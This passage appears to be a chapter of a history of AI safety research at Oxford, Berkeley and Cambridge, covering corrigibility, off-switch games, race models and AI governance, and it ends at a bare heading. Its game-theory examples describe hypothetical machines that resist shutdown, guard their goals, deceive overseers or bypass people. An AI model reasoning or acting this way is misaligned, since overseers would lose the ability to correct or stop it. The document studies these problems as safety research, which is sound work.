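Bostrom began the book that led to *Superintelligence* in 2009. According to Sandberg, the AI chapter outgrew that book because the risks from superintelligent systems, especially self-improving ones, turned out to be much deeper than expected. An early manuscript circulated at FHI's January 2011 conference, where Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind gave a talk. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts, and its members wrote research papers alongside the book. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a bestseller.

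FHI's staff also began to publish at AI conferences. Sandberg says they did this partly out of interest and partly because many AI researchers doubted there was any real science in AI safety.

### Two theses about intelligent machines

The book's case for worrying about AI depends on two claims that Bostrom had already made in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. That skill can be used for any purpose, so a highly intelligent machine could have counting grains of sand as its only final goal.

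The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. For example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi will produce more digits if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal, and if it has more computers. It therefore has reason to protect itself, guard its goal and acquire resources, even if it doesn't fear death or desire wealth for its own sake. If this thesis and the orthogonality thesis are both true, designers can't assume that an intelligent machine will be kind, or that a machine with a harmless goal will behave harmlessly.

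Bostrom argued that a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever ability moral understanding requires. He was answering a possible objection from believers in objective morality, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover moral truths and act on them. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants. Bostrom's argument succeeds largely because he defined intelligence narrowly.

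Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version of orthogonality by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. His argument doesn't show which goals engineers are likely to give their machines, which is harder to establish. Bostrom thought it was probably easier to build a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. Language models learn much about human values from their training text, which may weaken his point, although a machine can know what people value without pursuing it.

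Instrumental convergence also has exceptions, and Bostrom listed several himself. A machine may gain little by expanding if it has equally powerful rivals or if resources are hard to acquire. It might also change its final goal to win the trust of a trading partner. People often let their goals drift, and critics can cite this as evidence that intelligent beings don't always protect their goals. Bostrom suggested that people often do this because they don't know precisely what their goals are.

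Bostrom imagined a machine that has to make 32 paperclips. Even with such a modest goal, it could keep acquiring resources after making them in order to recheck the count, because each check makes success slightly more certain. It would eventually stop if its goals included even a small penalty for checking.

### Indifference, corrigibility and interruption

Before the book appeared, FHI had started work on one of these dangers, a machine's resistance to being shut down. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI that people don't fully trust and a guard ready to blow it up if it turns on them. A clever AI would seize the detonator first. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function, the score it gives to each possible outcome, so that it would gain nothing by preventing the explosion.

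Suppose the AI expects a score of 100 if the explosives don't go off and 0 if they do. Armstrong's rule changes the score of every outcome in which they go off:

new score = old score − expected score with the explosion + expected score without it

On average that gives 0 − 0 + 100 = 100, so the AI expects 100 either way. It might still betray its makers, but it has no reason to interfere with the detonator. Armstrong warned that the rule needed great care in an AI that can redesign itself, because such an AI might keep the rule while undermining its purpose.

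He then worked with three MIRI researchers on a broader version of the problem. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. The researchers studied the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button. They wanted a machine that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, builds only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise does its job.

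A fixed reward for shutting down won't make a machine indifferent to shutdown. If the machine expects 100 points from its work, a 50-point reward gives it a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button, while a 150-point reward gives it a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Armstrong's correction sets the reward exactly equal to what the machine expects from continuing its work. Soares and colleagues proved that, with this correction, the machine would not sacrifice any of its ordinary score to change the chance of a press.

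Unfortunately, the same proof implies that the machine would not give up even a fraction of a point to make sure the machines it builds obey the button. The correction also gives the machine a reason to get the button pressed after bad luck. Suppose the machine gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, which is worth 10, and the correction makes the pressed case worth 10 as well. Building the arm raises the expected score from 5 to 10, so the machine builds it. A more powerful machine might do something destructive after any bad luck so that people would shut it down.

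Soares and colleagues therefore did not reach a solution. They also opposed adding penalties for deceiving people, because a machine that still had reason to deceive would look for kinds of deception the penalty didn't cover. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster to stop it burning bread.

Eight years later, *Human Control* (2023) reported that no algorithm yet met all their criteria. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) instead used five separate goals in strict order of priority. Deference to people comes first and the task comes last, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh deference. Nayebi proved that this design has safety guarantees, but also that no general method can decide whether an agent altered by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible. Designers would still have to train a real system to apply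 the five goals correctly in unfamiliar situations.

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, which Armstrong wrote with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind in 2016, is about machines that learn by trial and error. It describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, although its designers would rather it went out.

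Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Suppose fetching a box is worth 10 points, sorting 6 and a forced stop 0. Q-learning, a common method, values going outside by the best action available next, which is worth 10, so the robot would still go out. Sarsa, another common method, uses the action the robot actually took, including forced stops. That averages 5, so the robot would stay in and sort boxes.

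Orseau and Armstrong modelled an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. They proved that, in this model, a Q-learning robot eventually acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, and that a simple change to Sarsa makes a robot using it do the same. The robot must sometimes be able to ignore interruptions early in its training, or it might never explore enough to learn the task. They proved a similar result for an idealised, extremely capable learner and offered it as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent machine would resist shutdown.

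The result is encouraging, but Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had given the robot the right reward. Soares and colleagues worried about machines whose designers had given them the wrong goal, which is when a shutdown button matters most.

### Drexler's alternative

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, joined FHI in 2011 and came to disagree with much of this research. His 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, appears in FHI's *Archived Papers*. According to Sandberg, Drexler criticised safety researchers for concentrating on agents with goals of their own. He thought many jobs had little need for such an agent, and that companies and engineers were likely to prefer other designs.

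Drexler pictured AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task. A drug company, for example, might use one service to search the scientific literature, another to propose molecules and a third to plan trials, while its staff decided what to do with the results. Together the services might match a superintelligence, but none would need a long-term plan. A translation service's task ends when the document is translated, so staying in operation after that would not help it complete the task.

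Bostrom could accept all of this and still hold that a machine with long-term goals would have reason to protect itself. His dispute with Drexler is about whether people will need to build such machines. Customers might want them anyway, because an agent that runs the whole project would save them from having to coordinate all those services themselves.

The AI agents of 2026 partly fit both descriptions. As Drexler expected, companies sell them as services, and users usually give them limited tasks. They also don't obviously have a single final goal that lasts from one job to the next. But the same general model may write software and analyse contracts, so it is much less specialised than the services in the drug company example. It can also work for hours, choosing its own intermediate steps and passing work to other agents. During a long job, it could have reason to get around a restriction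 that stops it from finishing, even if it has no goal beyond that job. Drexler's account better describes how companies package AI, but Bostrom's is more useful for predicting what may go wrong as jobs get longer.

### Assistance games at Berkeley

CHAI's researchers rejected the assumption behind much of FHI's work that designers give the machine a goal and then have to make it safe. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the three principles of the Berkeley approach. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it begins uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

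*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. The human knows her preferences, but the robot only assigns a probability to each set of preferences she might have, and updates these probabilities as it watches her. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn to help her get coffee, whereas a robot taught to copy her desires would want coffee itself.

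The human has reason to teach the robot, because both players do better when it understands what she wants. In one example, a person makes two items, and then a robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she considers only the value of her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but the robot can tell that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

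A robot that assumes people always act efficiently may learn less than one whose users are trying to teach it. The assistance games in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also give the person a reason to teach the robot, since her best action depends on what the robot currently believes as well as on what she wants.

### When it pays to defer

The centre's best-known result applies this idea to shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can carry out its plan immediately, switch itself off, or tell a person about the plan and let her decide whether to switch the robot off.

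Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to sell its owner's old bicycle. The sale is worth 10 points if she wants the bicycle gone and −10 if she doesn't, and the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she wants it gone. If it sells immediately, its expected score is (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2 points. If it switches itself off, it scores 0. If it lets her decide, she allows the sale when she wants it and stops it when she doesn't, so its expected score is (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6. The robot should let her decide, because its only objective is to do what is better for her, and she stops the sale only when stopping is better for her.

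Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot in this game never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person. It strictly gains if it thinks the plan might be good and might be bad. The answer can change when the person makes mistakes. The last column below assumes that she makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time:

| Robot's confidence that she wants the sale | Sell immediately | Wait for a perfect owner | Wait for an owner who errs 10% of the time |
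|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the owner is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a robot that is 60 per cent confident in its best guess should defer to her, but one that is 95 per cent confident should ignore her, because its guess is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot does better by deferring exactly when the person errs less often than it would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

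To solve this, designers need to match a robot's confidence to the evidence rather than just lower it, because a robot that underestimates what it knows will be less useful.

### Where the result fails

The off-switch result depends on the robot's uncertainty, and a robot that keeps learning becomes less uncertain. Researchers at MIRI called this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Such an AI might ask people about colours, but would have no reason to let them stop it from making paperclips. Soares and colleagues made a similar point in 2015 with the example of a machine that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work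 better. It would study the question but resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

Programming mistakes cause a related problem. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a game in which a machine has a 10 per cent chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases, the machine calculates a loss of 50 as a gain of 54 and carries on whatever the person says. This happens 5 per cent of the time, which lowers the person's expected score by 2.5 points. Since the most anyone can win is 2 points, she expects to lose however she plays.

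If programmers instead force the machine to obey a shutdown order, the human expects to gain 0.9. But if the machine can avoid situations in which the button works, she again expects to lose. Carey, whose research MIRI supported, concluded that a theorem about a correctly programmed machine is no substitute for a working shutdown button.

CHAI's own researchers found a problem that arises even when the machine is correctly programmed and the person is perfectly rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, considered what happens when each knows something the other doesn't. In their example, an AI has code that will delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely:

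| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative. A person with version 2.0 should agree, so the average result over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the AI runs the version 1.0 code without asking and waits only when it has the version 2.0 code. So an AI that cares only about the person's interests will sometimes bypass her. Garber and colleagues also proved that giving the person more information, or letting the two communicate a limited amount, can make the AI defer less.

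Other researchers relaxed further assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, because the original assumptions about both were typically unrealistic. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, studied a robot that serves several people. Those people may have an incentive to mislead it, as when someone who shares a thermostat exaggerates how cold she feels, and results from voting theory suggest that designers can't easily remove this incentive.

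These objections do not refute the original theorem, but they limit what a designer can conclude from it. Uncertainty about human preferences gives a machine a reason to accept correction, but that reason may disappear as the machine learns, or never exist if its programmers made a mistake.

### Measuring intelligence at Cambridge

Cambridge's technical researchers worked mainly at the Leverhulme Centre, where they studied how to compare the abilities of machines, people and other animals. In 2019 the centre ran the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that adapted experiments on animal intelligence into tests for AI. A typical test checked whether an agent would look for food that had disappeared behind a wall. The organisers kept the exact tests secret so that entrants couldn't train their systems on them.

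José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, also proposed a way to separate capability from generality. Given 100 tasks, ten at each of ten levels of difficulty, one system might complete every task in the five easiest levels and none above them, while another completes half of the tasks at every level. Both score 50, so they are equally capable on this measure, but the first is more general because it can be relied on for any task up to a certain difficulty. Measuring generality this way could help determine how far real systems resemble Drexler's specialised services, although the result depends on how the researchers rate difficulty.

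CSER did little alignment theory, the study of how to give machines the right goals. Its joint programme with the Leverhulme Centre, AI: Futures and Responsibility, lists its concerns as understanding the long-term effects of AI, finding ways to influence them and putting policies into practice. CSER probably did little alignment theory mainly because its staff were trained in subjects such as ecology and law, which suited them better to studying how societies fail. It also had less reason to build its own technical group because the Leverhulme Centre had partner groups under Bostrom and Russell.

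### What each group counted as progress

At FHI, a new concept could count as progress before anyone had expressed it mathematically. For example, the two theses gave other researchers a problem to work on, and the work on indifference began with a story about a detonator. But such concepts are hard to test, and their popularity is not evidence that they describe real machines.

MIRI's researchers valued theorems, including ones that ruled out their own proposals. The coin example was progress because it exposed a flaw in utility indifference that someone might otherwise have built into a machine. FHI's staff shared this attitude when they worked with MIRI, but with DeepMind they also got positive results for learning methods that engineers already used.

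CHAI researchers wanted both theorems and experiments. In their first paper on assistance games, they compared a person who demonstrates a task with one who demonstrates it in order to teach, and found that a simulated robot learned more from the teacher. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments on assistance games usually involved about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons in a small grid. The paper's own system worked with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, which suggests that assistance games can be used on larger problems. Carey's objection still applies, because even a very long list of goals can leave out the right one.

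The Leverhulme Centre's researchers wanted benchmarks that others could use to test their own systems. Their results are the easiest to check against real AI but the least directly relevant to the problem the other groups studied, because a system can pass every test of ability and still resist being switched off.

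## How did the institutes approach AI governance?

FHI's researchers treated governance mainly as a problem of competition between the few companies and countries that might build advanced AI. A safe design is of little use if the company that builds the most powerful system skips it to save time. Researchers at Cambridge also worried about competition, but gave more attention to the effects AI was already having on weapons and public debate. GCRI counted the projects trying to build human-level AI. The Future of Life Institute moved from funding research to campaigning.

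### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Luck determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster gives everyone a payoff of 0.

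Each team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. Each team's capability ranges from 0 to a maximum, µ. A team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible capability gap if µ is 1, but only half of that gap if µ is 2.

If two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1 are both completely safe, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's, each has a 50 per cent chance of building a successful AI. If one team then cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent, and its chance of winning without a disaster is 0.595 × 0.9, or about 54 per cent. This is still higher than 50 per cent, so the other team has a reason to cut its safety too.

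They stop when a further cut would no longer pay. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing, where s is the safety level. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is 1/n of the time with n teams. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so:

s = µ/(en)

In the example, s = 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team's chance of a successful AI has dropped from 50 to 25 per cent. Both teams would be better off if they kept all their precautions, but neither has a reason to do so alone.

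Disaster becomes more likely when teams know more. If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weak teams take more risks with safety. In this example, a team's best safety level is half its capability. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent.

If everyone knows both capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, it sets its safety at 0.3, because its rival would have to drop to 0 to catch up, and an AI built with no precautions is certain to fail. The average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster is again 67 per cent. The formulas give these results for other cases:

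| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Disaster is less likely when enmity between teams is lower and when the technology rewards skill more than risk-taking. Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ (the importance of skill relative to risk-taking) of 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team will rarely beat four others.

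Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams build trust, share discoveries and merge their projects. Their result on information is harder to apply because, as they acknowledged, keeping capabilities secret also makes it harder for teams to trust one another.

The model is better at showing which way a change pushes the risk than how large the risk is. It assumes that every team understands exactly how much danger it adds by cutting corners. A company that underestimates the danger would cut more, and a government could punish companies for cutting at all. It also assumes that being second is worth much less than being first, which is what critics of racing now dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a winner might not gain a decisive advantage over the losers, and that international cooperation could limit a rival's power at much lower risk.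 ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what people can.)

Other researchers still find the basic worry convincing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the 2013 model and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the threat of a large catastrophe may not persuade everyone to wait, because a company that waits can still be destroyed in a disaster its rival causes.

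Newer models also quantify the race, but their results depend heavily on their inputs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares three laboratories that race with three that follow a common rule. Using another group's forecast of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, it finds that the common rule would cut the risk to 5.8 per cent. If the initial risk is 25 per cent, the rule cuts it to 3.8 per cent, so the benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the initial risk is below about 11.8 per cent, no setting of the model reproduces the amount of racing it assumes. The median AI researcher's estimate is below that level, although it refers to overall risk, not the risk of development at full speed.

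### FHI's governance programme

The Future of Humanity Institute gave governance its own team in 2017, when Allan Dafoe, a political scientist from Yale, joined to set up the Governance of AI Program. In the research agenda the institute published the next year, he defined the problem as devising "global norms, policies, and institutions" that would best ensure people develop and use advanced AI well.

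Dafoe divided AI governance research into three areas. Research on the technical landscape covers what AI developers need and what they could build. AI politics covers what companies, governments and the public want, and how they might avoid an international arms race. Ideal governance covers the arrangements they should aim for. Dafoe thought solutions were needed by an unknown deadline that might be close, according to *Governing the AI Revolution*, a summary of one of his talks by CISAC, a Stanford security centre.

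The agenda brought political scientists, lawyers and historians into an institute that had mostly employed philosophers and mathematicians. Sandberg lists studies of the development of the atomic bomb and of the Baruch Plan, America's failed 1946 proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The studies gave FHI's researchers real cases of countries trying, or failing, to control a dangerous technology together.

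One of the team's most concrete proposals concerned the prize at the end of the race. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. They wanted companies to sign while such profits were still unlikely and the promise was therefore cheap. The donations would help people who lost their jobs and spread the benefits of AI across borders. The amount a company owed would depend on its profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

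| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion for the year.

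Signing would have cost far less than that in 2019, because the profits were distant and improbable. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1 per cent chance of earning them, discounted the payments at about 10 per cent a year and put the expected cost at $649 million. That was about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Their estimate seems to favour the proposal slightly, since a rate of exactly 10 per cent gives about $1 billion, but a large technology company could afford either sum.

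They also thought American courts would allow the promise, because judges assess a company's decision by what its managers could expect at the time. They compared the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them, but nobody could have known that when the company granted them.

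O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that government taxes on the profits could be better overall, but pointed out that persuading one company is easier than persuading a political majority, and that national taxes rarely benefit people abroad. They had a weaker answer to the risk that a company would hide its profits or refuse to pay. A company with profits on this scale could afford excellent lawyers, and might be more powerful than whoever tried to enforce the promise.

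The clause could also affect how carefully companies behave before anyone wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds it to the race model. Companies that expect to share in the winner's success mind losing less, which has much the same effect as lowering enmity. In the two-team example where neither team knows its own or the other's capability, halving enmity eliminated the danger. The clause only has this effect if the losers believe that the winner will pay.

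### China and the move out of Oxford

Many people in Washington and London assumed that the main AI race was between the United States and China. Ding (2018) examined that assumption for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. According to FHI, he translated Chinese policy documents, compared China's abilities with those of other countries, and talked to people who had advised Chinese companies and institutions. GovAI's summary of the report describes its index of national AI potential as new. China scored about half as high as the United States on the index and was ahead only in access to data.

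Such a finding could matter because, in the race model, a leader who knows that its lead is large can take more precautions, while one who wrongly believes that a rival is just behind will take fewer. Sandberg credits Ding with correcting several widespread misconceptions about competition between the two countries. An index from 2018 is of little use for judging the gap between them now, but a government still needs accurate information about its rivals to avoid racing when none is close.

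The governance team became FHI's largest. In 2021 it left Oxford to escape the Philosophy Faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

GovAI's recent work deals more with systems that people already use than the race model did. In 2025 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed "infrastructure" for AI agents, meaning shared technical systems that would help people trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it, govern how agents deal with one another, and detect and undo harm. In January 2026 GovAI's Sam Manning and the economist Tomás Aguirre estimated how well American workers could cope if AI took their jobs. They combined exposure to AI with factors such as savings, transferable skills and local job opportunities, and found about six million workers who were both highly exposed and badly placed to adapt. O'Keefe and colleagues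 had wanted to protect people like these, and a government could use the new study to identify who they might be.

### Cambridge and the language of racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman with their race model. Five years later, he and Stephen Cave, executive director of the Leverhulme Centre, wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that politicians and executives can do harm by describing AI development as a race, even if no race is under way. Such talk makes cooperation look naive and encourages people to treat safety rules as obstacles. It could also start a real race, since a government that hears its rival talk about winning will want to move faster. If someone did win, the concentration of power could itself be dangerous.

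Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh preferred to present AI as a shared project that could benefit everyone. Their argument is consistent with the race model, in which believing that rivals are hostile is enough to make a team take risks. But changing the language will not remove a real conflict of interest, because two companies that could each earn a fortune by being first will still have a reason to hurry. Researchers who warn about a race also risk spreading the idea of one, and FHI's model may have done so a little.

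In a second paper, published in 2019, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh tried to bridge the divide between people with near-term and long-term concerns about AI. The first group worried about problems such as biased hiring software, lost privacy and unemployment, and the second about machines at least as capable as humans. Each group often suspected the other of distracting attention from the real problem. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the split was a mistake because the problems are connected. For instance, a regulator who learns how to inspect the software that decides who gets a loan will be better prepared to inspect more powerful systems later.

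GCRI's Baum had made a similar proposal in 2018. He called the two groups "presentists" and "futurists" and suggested that a more important division was between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who develop it to benefit society. A presentist and a futurist could both want computer scientists to care more about the consequences of their work.

The case for addressing AI's present harms and existential risks together is strongest where one measure, such as better testing, helps with both. But research on removing bias from hiring software and research on making a superintelligent machine accept shutdown contribute little to each other, so an institute still has to choose how to spend its money. Cambridge's researchers could avoid this choice more easily because they had two centres, one with a remit much wider than catastrophe.

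CSER also had a founder, Rees, who had been sceptical about predictions of superintelligence. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) report in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that, in a 2003 book, Rees placed two of the best-known people making such predictions at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared their expectations to the Christian belief in the Rapture. They considered his scepticism reasonable at the time because the arguments were still speculative. His scepticism probably made it easier for CSER to work on risks that didn't depend on superintelligence.

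Military AI was one such risk. In 2019, Avin of CSER and Amadae, its future director, examined how machine learning could affect nuclear weapons. An error in a system that interprets warnings of an attack could be disastrous even if the system is no more intelligent than a spam filter. CSER researchers also contributed to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, according to *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's impact statement for Britain's national assessment of research.

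Another was the loss of reliable information. CSER ran workshops with the Alan Turing Institute and a British defence laboratory on "epistemic security", a society's ability to protect how people find out what is true. In 2020 Elizabeth Seger, Avin and colleagues described how this could fail in a crisis. During a pandemic, for example, a government may have a working vaccine but be unable to persuade enough people to take it. Its other efforts to limit the disaster also become harder if people no longer know whom to believe.

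Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues in Britain and China also studied cooperation between countries with different values. They argued in 2020 that mistrust between the West and East Asia came more from misunderstanding than from deep disagreement, and that people can often agree on a practical rule without agreeing on why it is right. For example, two governments might both want reliable medical software, even if one justifies it by individual rights and the other by social harmony. They recommended translating more documents and setting up joint research, similar to Ding's work at FHI. Their argument is weaker where governments understand each other but want incompatible things.

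The two Cambridge centres now combine much of this work in their joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility. Its researchers look for measures that would be useful across many possible futures, because nobody knows how AI will develop. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, though it may lead them to neglect measures that would help enormously but in only one future.

### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

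FHI and CSER did their best-known joint work on people who use AI to harm others. In February 2017 FHI's Miles Brundage and CSER's Avin chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which the Leverhulme Centre helped to organise. Participants came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. On the first day they heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then discussed possible attacks and defences in small groups. Fewer people met on the second day, when they voted on which defences seemed useful and practical.

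*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is a report of about 100 pages by 26 people from 14 institutions, according to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018). Seven of the 26 gave FHI as an affiliation, four gave CSER and three gave OpenAI.

Brundage and colleagues considered only AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. They left out accidents and the "race to the bottom" on safety that FHI had modelled, although they called such threats real and urgent. This narrower scope let them write for security experts who had no interest in superintelligence.

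They expected AI to change security in three ways. It would make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more targets. It would make new attacks possible. And attacks would become more effective, more precisely aimed and harder to trace. They illustrated these changes in three domains:

- In digital security, a criminal could automate spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a deceptive message for one particular victim. Such messages had previously taken too much work to send to thousands of people.
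- In physical security, an attacker could direct a swarm of thousands of tiny drones, which no group of human pilots could do.
- In political security, a government could analyse mass surveillance data automatically, and a propagandist could fake videos or write different messages for different voters.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* made four main recommendations. It urged policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and AI researchers to take the possible misuse of their work seriously and let it influence what they study and whom they warn. It also called for the field to borrow good practices from areas such as computer security, and for more kinds of people to take part in the discussion.

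The report's recommendations are rather general, and its most practical ideas are among its suggestions for further research. One was that researchers assess the risks of a discovery before publishing it. They could publish only part of their work, for example by describing a method without releasing the code, or releasing the code without the trained model. The less they shared, the more skill a criminal would need to copy the result, but the harder it would be for honest researchers to check or use it. Another suggestion was to let people use a system remotely, under conditions, without giving them a copy.

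### Did the report delay GPT-2?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for deception or abuse. The University of Cambridge said in its statement that OpenAI delayed publication "in accordance with the CSER recommendation".

The timing and reasoning are consistent with the report having influenced the decision, but OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which explains the decision, does not mention the report. It quotes the company's Charter, in which OpenAI had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. The Charter came out in April 2018, about seven weeks after the report, so the report could have influenced it. OpenAI's staff could equally have contributed the same idea to both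 documents.

Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei of OpenAI also co-wrote the report. They announced it in OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), which listed risk assessment before publication among the report's possible solutions and said that OpenAI had spent two years working out its internal policies on such issues. Clark and Amodei had attended the 2017 workshop. They later signed the GPT-2 announcement with others, including Brundage, who had by then moved from FHI to OpenAI.

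Some of the people who made the recommendation later helped carry it out, so it is misleading to describe the delay as a company following outside advice. The workshop may still have mattered, because it brought them together with security experts and gave them a worked-out argument to use inside the company. But OpenAI's account does not show that it would have released the full model without the report.

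CSER's share of the credit is even harder to separate. The recommendation was as much FHI's as CSER's, and OpenAI thanked FHI's Dafoe and Ding, but nobody from CSER, for comments on a draft of its announcement. The statement supports this claim with a testimonial from the Partnership on AI, an industry coalition, not from anyone at OpenAI. The report probably contributed to the delay, but Cambridge claimed more than the evidence supports.

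OpenAI knew from the beginning that other researchers could reproduce the model, so it could only hope to gain time by delaying the release. It released larger versions in stages and shared the full model with selected partners before making it public in November 2019. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the partnerships worth repeating.

### Counting the projects

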